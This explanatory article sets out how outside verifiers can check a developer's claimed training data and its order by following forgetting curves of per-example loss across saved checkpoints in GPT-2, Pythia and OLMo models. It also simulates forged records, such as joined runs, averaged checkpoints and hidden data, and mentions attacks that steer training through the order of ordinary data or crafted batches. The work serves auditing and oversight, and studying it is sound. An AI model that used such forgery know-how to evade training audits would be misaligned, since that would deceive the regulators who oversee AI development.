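# Forgetting curves of memorized examples as a timestamp for training data order

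## Per-example loss, checkpoints and the question a verifier asks

Right after training on a passage, a language model predicts it better than before, and usually better than comparable text it has never trained on. This advantage shrinks as the model trains on other material. A forgetting curve plots the remaining advantage against the number of training steps since the model last trained on the passage. The advantage measured later in training is therefore a clue to when that last exposure happened.

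In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used this pattern in trying to give an outside auditor, the verifier, a way to check a developer's account of what a model trained on. An auditor who knows the training data knows what to test for, such as skills that a model might pick up from texts on writing cyber-exploits. But a developer with something to hide has reason to falsify the account.

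### Steps, losses and saved weights

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into corrections, slightly adjusts all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that batch more probable. In the Pythia models, a family built for research on training, each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2.1 million tokens. A full run takes 143,000 steps.

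The per-example loss measures how badly the model predicts one given passage. For a passage $x$ of $N$ tokens and a model with weights $\theta$, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in turn:

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the three tokens of a passage, the loss is 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.1 per token. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 on any text. Training lowers the loss by an amount that depends heavily on the text.

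A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they can resume a run after a crash. Resuming properly also requires the optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages of past corrections for every weight, which together take up twice as much room as the weights themselves. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on checkpoint storage, warns of spikes or noisy updates when a run resumes without this state, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also counts it as essential for a restart. Computing a loss requires only the weights, so a verifier who has nothing else can measure how well a model predicts any passage but cannot faithfully rerun the training that came next.

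A checkpoint that only the developer holds proves little to anyone else, since the developer could alter or swap the file before an audit. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the string beyond recognition, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. The developer hands over the hash on the day of the save and can keep the committed checkpoint secret until the audit. The verifier then recomputes the hash from the file, and a match shows that the file has not changed since that day. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose only hashes, and supply the full data and weights on a secure computing cluster during the check.

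File names don't give comparable assurance. Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the Pythia models, records that the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on a deduplicated version of the data until late February 2026, when models trained on the standard version replaced them under those names. Before then, a published comparison of random seeds had mixed models trained on the two versions without its readers knowing.

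A hash fixes which file existed on which day, but not how the file was made, so a developer can hash a checkpoint that no honest training run produced. Choi and colleagues point out that it is easy to invent a false history for a finished model, for example by claiming that training began from the finished weights. Their protocol makes this harder by deriving the run's random seed from the data. The developer hashes every data point, then hashes the joined results together with a 32-bit number of its own choosing to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the data, and the choice of validation set, which is text of the same kind as the training data that the model never trains on. Changing one bit of one document therefore changes the whole order.

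### Three claims in one question

A training segment is the data used between two consecutive checkpoints. The training record, which Choi and colleagues call a training transcript, consists of the data in order, the training settings and the checkpoints. Given two committed checkpoints and a claimed training segment, the verifier asks whether the model trained on that data between those checkpoints.

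A verifier can answer by loading the earlier checkpoint, training on the claimed segment and checking whether the result lands close to the later checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. Choi and colleagues treat this as the ground truth for a suspicious segment, but they rule it out for a whole run, since a government that reran everything would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. Measuring losses takes far less. They estimate that their new tests, run on a sample of 1% of the data, would use 1.3% of the computation of the original training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it. A small sample can miss small lies, and they aim to catch records that deviate on a substantial share of the data.

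A yes to the verifier's question makes three claims. The first, inclusion, is that the model trained on the listed data at all; a developer might list more than it used. The second, timing, is that the model trained on that data in this interval and no other. For this claim, a forgetting curve can add to an ordinary test of whether a passage was in the training data. The third, completeness, is that the model trained on nothing else in the interval. Losses on the listed passages cannot establish completeness, because the verifier has no copy of the undisclosed text on which to compute a loss. Choi and colleagues concede this and rely instead on retraining and on the size of the weight changes between checkpoints.

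### One passage over five checkpoints

If the verifier finds a loss of 2.31 on a passage from the claimed segment, when text in general scores about 3, that alone does not show whether the model trained on the passage. A standard legal disclaimer gets a low loss even from a model that never processed that particular copy, because the wording is predictable or because there are many near-copies. A page of chemical names may still have a high loss right after the model has trained on it. A raw loss reflects both the difficulty of the passage and the effect of training on it, and difficulty usually varies between passages by much more than a single exposure changes the loss.

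Two comparisons help to separate them. Comparing the passage's loss with the loss on unseen text of the same kind accounts for the model's general progress, which lowers the loss on almost everything as training goes on. Comparing it with the passage's own loss at an earlier checkpoint accounts for how easy the passage was to begin with. The invented figures below follow one paragraph from a cookery blog, which the model processed once, between steps 11,000 and 12,000.

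| Checkpoint (step) | Loss on the passage | Average validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.60 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| 11,000 | 2.57 | 3.07 | 0.50 |
| 12,000 | 2.31 | 3.05 | 0.74 |
| 13,000 | 2.41 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| 14,000 | 2.44 | 3.01 | 0.57 |

The passage is easy to predict. At step 11,000, before the model has trained on it, its loss is already 0.50 below the validation average, and a verifier who looked only at that checkpoint might have taken it for training data. Between steps 11,000 and 12,000 its loss drops by 0.26 while the validation average drops by 0.02, so 0.24 of the drop is specific to this passage. The gap then narrows. At step 14,000 the passage's loss is still 0.13 lower than at step 11,000, but nearly half of that is progress the model made on all text. The gap between the passage's loss and the validation average is its memorization score, and the change in that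 gap from one checkpoint to the next is its memorization delta.

If a developer claimed that the model was trained on the paragraph between steps 12,000 and 13,000, the 0.12 decrease in the gap over that segment would be evidence against the claim. But the table might look exactly the same if the developer had secretly added a collection of texts to the training data between steps 11,000 and 12,000.

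In practice, the loss on one passage fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint for reasons unrelated to that passage, and a near-copy elsewhere in the segment can lower it too, so a verifier would average over many passages. A constant difference in difficulty between cookery blogs and the validation text cancels when the verifier compares two checkpoints, but the difference may change if the model is improving faster on recipes than on other text. A developer who can choose the validation set could also pick unusually hard text and inflate every gap, which is one reason to let the seed choose it.

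### Four measures of memorization

Besides the loss gap, many experiments on memorization report the share of tokens predicted exactly, meaning the fraction of positions where the correct token is the model's top choice. Extractability is a stricter measure: a passage is extractable if the model continues it word for word when given its opening. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the common version, with a 32-token opening and a 32-token continuation, where the model always chooses its most probable token. Membership inference tests whether a given example was in a model's training data, based on the model's behaviour. The crudest form classifies any passage with a loss below some threshold as a member, and testers judge it by how many true members it finds at a given false alarm rate.

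Measures of memorization can fade at different speeds after the same exposure. A token can lose probability and still rank first, but one wrong token makes a passage no longer extractable. Guesses about whether a single passage was in the training data can fall towards chance while a small average gap in loss persists over thousands of passages.

Eichin and colleagues saw such a divergence while memorization was building up in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They followed sequences that the finished model could recite. By step 10,000 the model already ranked the right token first at more than 80% of positions in these sequences, almost double the rate for control sequences, but strict extractability lagged behind. They also failed to reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier catalogue listed as extractable. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they suspect minor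 numerical differences in hardware and software. So two laboratories could disagree about whether the same checkpoint recites the same passage, which makes extractability an awkward basis for an accusation.

### Pythia and OLMo

Testing this requires a model whose checkpoints, data and data order are all public, and few such models exist. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which needed fairly dense checkpoints, used four model families: Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal models.

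*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models from the research group EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one version trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and one trained on a deduplicated copy. The developers saved weights at initialization, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and a script rebuilds every batch. The project's instructions, in a copy that the software index ecosyste.ms made in March 2025, include a hash for the deduplicated data file so that researchers can confirm they have the right one.

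The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens and the models trained on it stopped at about 300 billion, so most passages appeared once and some never appeared. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, and training went through it about one and a half times. Roughly half of its passages therefore appeared a second time, which restarted their forgetting curves.

EleutherAI later added runs with other random seeds. Its release page, *pythia 160m seed1*, lists nine extra runs for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, with files that record each seed's data order. Three more runs at the 160-million size share their starting weights and differ only in data order. These three runs are close to an ideal control for a timestamp, because the same passage appears at different points in training in otherwise matching runs.

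The spacing of the checkpoints limits what a verifier can observe. EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* gives the interval between regular checkpoints as 2,097,152,000 tokens, or just over a million sequences. The model has had no time to forget a passage from the last batch before a save, but it has had almost 1,000 steps to forget one from the start of the segment. An average over the segment mixes passages of all these ages, and any effect that decays within a few dozen steps has largely disappeared by the time of the save. The spacing has also limited Pythia users studying other questions. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* is a new run with checkpoints saved every 50 steps through one early transition, because the released checkpoints were too far apart to resolve it.

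Sources disagree on whether Pythia also publishes optimizer states. Eichin and colleagues write that it provides none, so they left out one of Adam's two running averages and estimated the other from samples of training data. The 2025 instructions offered the states for the final step, and the rest on request by email. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists them for all 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. Pythia Paths reports many such files for other sizes, with inconsistent naming and coverage, and cautions that exact resumption remains unproven until someone replays a step and obtains the recorded result. Optimizer states aren't needed to measure loss, but they matter a good deal for retraining a segment.

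OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes how researchers resumed training from OLMo's public checkpoints with new passages mixed in, and notes that such an experiment depends on knowing exactly what the model sees and when. The second-generation models are larger than most Pythia models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and lists the full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints as released. The list does not mention a ready-made file of the data order like Pythia's, so an outsider would presumably have to rebuild the order from the data and code.

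Each batch for the 7-billion-parameter model holds 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the main phase of training covers 3.9 trillion tokens. The earliest public checkpoint was saved after about 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints of this model between steps 1,000 and 928,646, all but the last at multiples of 1,000. For this model, 1,000 steps cover 4.2 billion tokens, twice as many as in Pythia. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the next generation's 7-billion-parameter model trains on 5.9 trillion tokens in the main phase and reaches 6.05 trillion by the end of two shorter phases.

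The end of an OLMo 2 run is harder to date than the end of a Pythia run. After the main phase, Walsh and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter model three times, for 50 billion tokens each and in three different random orders, and then averaged the three sets of weights. No single training segment leads up to the released model, so dating its last 50 billion tokens would require checkpoints from before the averaging.

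## Matching data segments to checkpoints in GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues first made the case for dating training data by its loss. They used four small models, training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 themselves and taking the other three from the Pythia family. Training passages stood out from unseen text most strongly at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them, and less at later ones. As far as they knew, nobody had described this local effect before.

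### Score, delta and plain loss drop

Let $\ell_j(x)$ be the loss on passage $x$ at checkpoint $j$, and let $V_j$ be the average loss on the validation set at the same checkpoint. The memorization score and the memorization delta are

$$M_j(x) = V_j - \ell_j(x), \qquad \Delta_j(x) = M_j(x) - M_{j-1}(x)$$

Substituting the score into the delta and regrouping the terms gives

$$\Delta_j(x) = \big[\ell_{j-1}(x) - \ell_j(x)\big] - \big[V_{j-1} - V_j\big]$$

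The left bracket is the drop in the passage's own loss over the segment, and the right bracket is the drop in the validation average. The validation drop is the same for every passage at that checkpoint, so sorting passages by delta gives the same order as sorting them by raw loss drop. If the loss on a recipe falls by 0.26 over a segment and the loss on a list of chemical names falls by 0.05, the recipe ranks higher whether the validation average fell by 0.02 or by 2.

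A test that uses only these ranks therefore needs no validation set, so a developer cannot influence it by filling the validation set with hard text. The validation average still matters when a verifier compares checkpoints.

### A grid of segments and checkpoints

The GPT-2 model trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. It trained for 18,000 steps on batches of 491,520 tokens, about 8.8 billion tokens in total and a little less than one pass through the data. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then declined to a tenth of that.

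They used the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile. They looked at three windows of training: the first 19 checkpoints, the checkpoints from step 62,000 to step 80,000, and the last 19 checkpoints. Their plots cover all three windows for the smallest model, the middle window for the 410-million-parameter model, and the middle and late windows for the largest.

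A verifier who has the developer's record can compute the average score of every segment at every checkpoint and arrange the scores in a grid, with one row per segment and one column per checkpoint. The cell for segment 9 at checkpoint 9 holds the average score on text that the model has just trained on. The cells to its left should be close to zero because those checkpoints are older than the segment. The cells to its right show how much of the score remains after another 1,000 steps, another 2,000 and so on, so each row is a coarse forgetting curve. The scores below are invented, but they have the shape that Choi and colleagues found.

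| | Checkpoint 8 | Checkpoint 9 | Checkpoint 10 | Checkpoint 11 | Checkpoint 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 9 | 0.001 | **0.031** | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Segment 10 | −0.002 | −0.001 | **0.030** | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Segment 11 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | **0.029** | 0.015 |
| Segment 12 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | **0.031** |

The highest score in every row is on the diagonal, where the segment and the checkpoint match. This pattern would not be visible in the raw losses. If the average validation loss falls by 0.02 from each checkpoint to the next, the loss on segment 9 keeps falling after checkpoint 9 and is lowest at checkpoint 12, because the model's general improvement outweighs its forgetting.

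The diagonal is even sharper in the deltas. In the row for segment 9, they are +0.030 at checkpoint 9, then −0.016, −0.004 and −0.002. At checkpoint 10 the score is still about half its peak, but the delta is well below zero. Choi and colleagues computed losses on all of the training data for the GPT-2 run, and there too the match was clearer in the deltas than in the scores.

A few passages with very large loss drops could produce a high average on their own, and a verifier who sampled 1% of the data would usually miss them. Choi and colleagues therefore counted how many passages had high or low deltas. In the diagonal cells of the GPT-2 grid, most passages had a delta above the median, and unusually few fell into the bottom tenth. The effect therefore extends over much of a segment, and a sparse random sample can detect it. It was weakest at checkpoint 1, where segment 1 had only marginally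 more passages above the median than any other segment, presumably because the loss on all text was falling steeply at that point.

The delta doesn't reliably show whether a single passage was just trained on. The distributions of deltas for just-trained text and other text overlapped to varying degrees, so a passage whose delta fell in the overlap could belong to either group.

### A second pass and a wrong order

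Most passages in the main GPT-2 run were new to the model, so the peak might have been a response to novelty. Choi and colleagues trained another GPT-2 model for two passes over the same data, in a fresh random order each time, with the first pass ending at checkpoint 9. The diagonal persisted through the second pass, even though the model had already trained on every passage. A verifier can therefore check the order of each pass separately. But a second exposure restarts a passage's forgetting curve, so the curve reflects the latest exposure more than earlier ones.

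In another control, they trained a GPT-2 model on the data in a random order different from the one they used to build the grid. The diagonal pattern depended on having the right order. If it had come from a peculiarity of the passages listed under segment 9 or of the weights at checkpoint 9, it would have appeared with the wrong order too.

The control also suggests what a false record looks like. When a developer randomly reshuffles the passages in an 18-segment run, about one in 18 lands in its true segment by chance. Each claimed segment is then a mixture of all the true ones, so its average score rises slowly over the whole run without a single peak.

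### Model size and the end of training

A 1,000-step segment of a Pythia run contains 1,024,000 sequences, so sampling 10%, 1% or 0.1% of it means measuring the loss on roughly 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 sequences. The sample size a verifier needs depends on the model. In the 70-million-parameter model, the memorization effect faded as training progressed, and fewer rows had their maximum on the diagonal at the lower sampling rates. Over its last 18 checkpoints, the histograms of deltas for just-trained text and for validation text nearly coincided. The 1-billion-parameter model gave a clear diagonal with 0.1% of the data, even at the last few checkpoints.

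Choi and colleagues link the weaker signal late in training to the shrinking learning rate, since smaller updates change the model less. The model may also have had less left to learn from the passages in the late Pythia window because, unlike those in the middle window, it had seen them all once before. Training finished its first pass through the deduplicated Pile before step 100,000, and the last 19 checkpoints begin at step 125,000. The experiment cannot separate these two possible causes, but the signal was still present in the 1-billion-parameter model.

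Three Pythia model sizes give limited support for a claim about scale, and the paper describes its evidence as suggestive. According to the paper, the tests would probably need adjusting for models trained for many passes over a smaller dataset, as image models often are.

### A test of the claimed order

A grid can persuade someone who looks at it, but a verifier needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a record. Choi and colleagues propose one in an appendix. For checkpoint $i$, the verifier estimates the median delta $z$ over passages drawn from all of the training data. It then draws $n$ passages at random from the segment that the developer claims for that checkpoint, and counts the number $t$ whose delta exceeds $z$. If the claimed segment is merely a random selection from the training data, each passage has an even chance of exceeding the median, and $t$ behaves like the number of heads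 in $n$ tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a count at least as high as $t$ is

$$p = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-n}$$

Suppose that 55 of 100 sampled passages exceed the median. A fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so this is very weak evidence. If 550 of 1,000 passages exceed the median, the proportion is the same but $p$ is about 0.0009, because 550 is more than three standard deviations (of about 15.8 each) above the expected 500.

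The verifier's null hypothesis is that the developer's order is *wrong*, so an honest developer needs a small $p$. The threshold limits how often a false record passes, while an honest developer's risk of failing depends on the true share of passages that exceed the median. If that share is 55% and the verifier requires $p$ below 0.05, an honest record passes only about a quarter of the time with 100 passages, and about 93% of the time with 1,000. In a small model late in training, where the share may be barely above half, an honest developer could fail with either sample size. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier test a larger sample after a failure. The verifier rejects the record or investigates further, for example by retraining the segment, only if it fails again.

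They also suggest pooling the counts from all the checkpoints, which requires few passages from each. With 100 passages from each of 18 segments and a share of 55% throughout, the total is 990 of 1,800, and $p$ falls to about 0.00001. However, if one segment is entirely false and its share is 50%, the expected total is 985, and $p$ is still only about 0.00003. A pooled test can therefore show that a record is broadly right but miss a segment that is entirely made up, so a verifier who cares about single segments has to test each one separately, with larger samples.

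The coin-toss calculation assumes that the passages are independent, and the developer's random shuffling supplies most of that independence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the general argument. If a developer shuffled the data at random and a model has no connection to that training run, the developer's order is no more likely to fit the model than any other shuffle. Ranking the developer's order among many random reorderings, by any measure of fit, therefore gives an exact $p$-value. The $p$-value is exact even if some passages resemble each other or some are harder than others.

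The guarantee weakens when a developer shuffles larger units than the verifier counts. If a developer shuffles whole documents and then cuts each into five passages, all five land in the same segment and their deltas may rise or fall together. In the worst case, 550 of 1,000 passages provide no more evidence than 110 of 200 documents, and $p$ rises from 0.0009 to about 0.09. Sampling one passage per document avoids this.

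The published formula also overstates the evidence because it leaves out the error in the median, which the verifier only estimates. The protocol uses as many reference passages as passages from the claimed segment. With 1,000 of each, the error in the estimated median is about as large as the sampling error in the count, and a count of 550 gives a $p$ of about 0.013 when both are included. A verifier can easily reduce the error in the median by using many more reference passages.

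The test also cannot detect the order of data within a segment. Every passage from step 8,001 to step 9,000 counts towards the same total at checkpoint 9, so a developer could rearrange those 1,000 batches without changing which passages the verifier samples from. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues require at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data. With only one, the whole pass would be a single segment and the test could not check its order at all. Order within a segment can matter for security, because other researchers have shown that an attacker can steer a model's training by choosing the order of ordinary data. Only retraining the segment might expose such an attack.

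### Why the hash has to fix the order

Passing this test would prove much less if developers could choose the order freely. A developer who trained on 8.6 million passages and wanted to hide 1,000 forbidden ones could simply submit the true record with harmless passages in their place. More than 99.9% of each claimed segment would be correct, and the count above the median would hardly change.

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the hash-derived seed prevents this. The verifier computes the seed from the list that the developer hands over, and because that list now contains 1,000 different passages, nearly every passage gets a different place in the order. The model trained in the old order, so the new order matches its checkpoints no better than chance, and the share above the median drops to about half in every segment. A small sample is therefore enough to detect the lie, even though it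 concerns only a hundredth of a percent of the data.

The core of Choi and colleagues' argument for uniqueness is that if the checkpoints fit the order derived from a dataset better than they fit a random order, then that dataset is the only one anybody could feasibly find that would have produced them through truthful training. The argument needs both the hash and the data-order test. Many slightly different datasets could fit the checkpoints well if the order didn't depend on a hash, and nobody would know whether the model was trained in that order without the test.

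The hash also blocks a subtler forgery. An attacker who knows a model's current weights can construct a batch of data that pushes them in a chosen direction, for instance towards a finished model whose real history the attacker wants to conceal. Doing this batch by batch would produce a false record that passes a check by retraining. The hash prevents this by making the data order depend on the complete dataset, so the attacker cannot know what the weights will be when a given batch comes up, and any change to the batch reshuffles everything. Choi and colleagues concede that data which pushed every plausible set of weights in the same direction would get around this, but they knew of no way to make such data.

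The 32-bit number that the developer contributes to the seed allows several experiments on the same data. It also lets the developer choose among about 4.3 billion orders for any dataset, one of which might fit the checkpoints better than the rest. A rough calculation suggests that searching for the best order helps very little. If each passage fills GPT-2's 1,024-token window, a segment has about 480,000 passages, and the share above the median in a random segment of that size varies by only 0.07 percentage points. The best of 4.3 billion orders would raise a single segment from 50% to about 50.5%. If the developer knew in advance which 1,000 positions the verifier was going to check, the same search could raise the share among those to almost 60%, so the verifier should choose them at random after the record is final.

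Choi and colleagues give a looser, informal argument for the starting weights, which the seed also determines. A neural network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output, so every trained model has a huge number of equivalent versions with differently arranged weights. A random starting point is equally likely to lead to any of them, so it is very unlikely to lead near the particular one that a forger needs. This argument assumes, without proof, that the equivalent versions lie far apart, and it fails for single-layer linear models, in which every starting point leads to roughly the same weights.

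The scheme also requires the dataset to be complete before training starts, since any later addition would change the seed. A developer who receives data in instalments can compute a new seed for each one, if each is large enough to make guessing its order infeasible. The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model's own behaviour generates the data, leaving nothing to hash beforehand. The uniqueness argument covers only truthful training, so a developer could still insert undisclosed batches between the listed ones and pass the data-order test.

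### The same pattern in larger models

The closest replication so far came a year later, when Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) built the same kind of grid for Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They used the versions trained on the deduplicated Pile and the checkpoints up to step 95,000, which they treated as the end of the first pass through the data. They sampled 100 sequences from each 1,000-step segment and 2,000 validation sequences.

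Their method comes from econometrics, where researchers estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group that it affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. Here the affected group is a training segment and the validation set is the comparison. If $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average log-likelihood of a group at checkpoint $c$, the estimated effect of training on segment $g$ is

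$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\text{val}) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\text{val})\big]$$

At the first checkpoint after training on the segment, $c = g$, this is the segment's average memorization delta, apart from a factor for the number of tokens, because the log-likelihood is the negative of the summed loss. At later checkpoints it still measures the change since the checkpoint before the exposure, whereas the delta measures only the latest change. The derivation also shows that the delta assumes the losses of the two groups would have changed in parallel if the model had never trained on the segment.

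Lesci and colleagues found an effect immediately after exposure (the diagonal) in every model size. It was stronger early in training than late and followed the learning rate. Larger models retained more of the effect after the diagonal, and the average effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure. They found no lasting effect in the 70-million-parameter model, but with 100 sequences per segment they could have missed a small one. The 10% samples of Choi and colleagues were about a thousand times as large and could reveal much fainter traces.

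The grids for models of different sizes were similar enough that the 410-million-parameter model's grid predicted much of the 12-billion-parameter model's. A verifier has to know how strong an honest signal should be before treating a weak one as suspicious, and a small model trained on the same data could provide that estimate with little compute. The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, were worse predictors. The results also conflict with a study by the Pythia developers, which found that a sequence's position in the training order made no difference to how well the model memorized it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two groups got different results because they used different measures and statistics.

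Kuditipudi and colleagues used a single checkpoint. To show that one model descends from another, they tested whether passages from later in a training run have higher likelihood under the suspect model, using the rank correlation between likelihood and position in the training order. To remove differences in difficulty, they subtracted the log-likelihood that an unrelated model gives to the same passage, whereas a delta would subtract the log-likelihood from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Subtracting the unrelated model's scores cut the amount of text they needed by a factor of ten.

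Among models of around 7 billion parameters, the correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, too small to date an individual passage. But a correlation of 0.01 over a million sequences is ten standard errors from zero, and the test gave extremely small $p$-values once the sample was large enough. One comparison repeated the wrong-order control at 6.9 billion parameters. The model trained on the deduplicated Pile showed a clear correlation with the order of its training data. The model of the same size trained on the standard Pile, in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the deduplicated Pile's order.

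The trace also survived further training. Of 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia on new data, all but four gave a $p$-value of at most $10^{-8}$, and those four were all of the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion parameters. The order of the first pass was still detectable in an OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training. In a later OLMo version it was detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, although this took 256 million tokens of test text and gave a weaker result, with $p$ below $10^{-4}$.

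Using the same test, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence ($p$-value of $10^{-60}$) that the 2.8-billion-parameter model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the standard Pile, although EleutherAI's documentation lists it as trained on the deduplicated version. The test required no retraining. If a grid computed for this model from the deduplicated order has no diagonal, that would reflect the apparent error in the documentation, not the model's memory.

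Neither group tested models above 12 billion parameters, and the evidence from larger models is less direct. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 200 documents and measured how many they could then reproduce exactly. Models of 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of the documents on average, even after up to six passes, while 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% after one pass. The 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter ones, probably because the researchers used the same training settings for all sizes. Exact reproduction is a much cruder measure than loss, and the result does not show how quickly models forget. It suggests that the initial peak after one exposure keeps growing with model size, but that the growth also depends on the training settings.

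Later work on verification mainly tries to improve on the method. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a check based on gradients, reimplements the memorization score and delta as a baseline. Its segments of only 10 steps leave the model very little time to forget, and a developer would have to save a hundred times as many checkpoints as Pythia's did. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma object that the memorization method misses undeclared data, as Choi and colleagues had conceded. They instead record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and exactly replay a few randomly chosen updates. With this approach, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

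## False training records tested with the same signal

A training record can list its data in the right order and still be false. Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false record: one that joins two separate training runs, one with checkpoints that no training produced, one that lists data the model skipped, and one that omits data the model trained on. Memorization tests detected the joined runs, the untrained checkpoints and, except in a very small model, the skipped data. They cannot detect omitted data. To find it, a verifier has to examine the weights and retrain part of the run.

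### Retraining as the reference test

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the use of checkpoints as evidence, in order to settle who owns a model. The owner periodically saves the weights during training and records which data came next. A verifier then retrains a few stretches to check whether each checkpoint leads to the next. The scheme only has to withstand forgers who use less computation than the original training took, since a thief who used as much could have trained their own model. Choi and colleagues need something stricter, because a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to put a lot of resources into faking the record.

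Retraining never lands on exactly the same weights, so the verifier needs a measure of how close is close enough. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be two consecutive checkpoints in the record, and let $\hat W_i$ be the weights that the verifier gets by starting from $W_{i-1}$ and training on the claimed segment. The reproduction error is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

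where the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. It expresses the gap between the two end points as a share of the average distance travelled. If both runs end 10 units from the starting checkpoint and 0.5 units from each other, the error is 0.05. If they end 10 units away in directions at right angles to each other, it is 1.41.

A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a chosen tolerance in nearly all repetitions. Raising the tolerance lets more false segments through but rejects fewer honest ones. The verifier can set it by retraining the same segment several times and measuring how far apart the results are. *Proof-of-Learning* defines another reference distance, the average distance between two unrelated models with the same architecture and dataset. Dividing the error by the distance between the segment's two checkpoints is stricter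 late in training, when the learning rate is low and consecutive checkpoints are close together.

Retraining a segment takes as much computation as the developer used to train it, so a verifier can retrain only a few. If two of 18 segments are false and the verifier retrains two at random, it misses both false ones about 78% of the time. Other researchers had already pointed out this weakness in the original scheme. Loss measurements take little enough computation to run on every segment, and the protocol of Choi and colleagues uses them mainly to choose which segments to retrain.

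### Two runs joined together

In the first simulation, the record switched from one GPT-2 training run to another after the ninth checkpoint. A model with such a record could have trained on anything before the switch. Both parts of the record followed a proper data order, and the segments after the switch have the usual peak on the diagonal because the second run did train on them.

The ninth and tenth checkpoints, on either side of the join, were much farther apart than other neighbouring checkpoints, which is enough to put the segment between them on the list for retraining. The memorization scores of the older segments also fell abruptly to near zero at the join. In the invented grid of the previous section, segment 9 scores 0.031 at checkpoint 9 and still scores 0.015 at checkpoint 10. If the record had switched runs between those two checkpoints, the second score would be close to zero,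 because the model at checkpoint 10 would never have trained on segment 9.

Only this test relies on the long tail of the forgetting curve. The others compare a segment with the checkpoints immediately before and after it, where the signal is strongest. A model that forgot everything within a thousand steps would have no tail to cut off. Lesci and colleagues found no lasting effect in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, at least with their small samples, so the test may not help much with models that small.

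The tail is also faint. For clarity, Choi and colleagues used all of the training data to plot the joined record. How much data a verifier would need depends on how widely the scores vary between passages. If their standard deviation were 0.5, an average over 4,800 passages (about 1% of a GPT-2 segment) would have a standard error of 0.007, nearly as large as a tail of 0.009. Pooling nine earlier segments with tails of that size would reduce the standard error to 0.0024, enough to make a sudden drop to zero visible. A verifier who already suspects a particular checkpoint because of the weight distance can pool this way, since they know which segments should have left a trace.

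### Checkpoints that were averaged and not trained

A false record may also contain checkpoints that are weighted averages of two others. In the second simulation, the GPT-2 model trained normally up to the fifth checkpoint, and the later ones, up to the final checkpoint, were averages. The validation loss curve ran smoothly through the averaged checkpoints, so it didn't reveal them. But in the memorization grid, even with a sample of only 1% of the data, the diagonal was clearly visible for the trained checkpoints and missing for the averaged ones.

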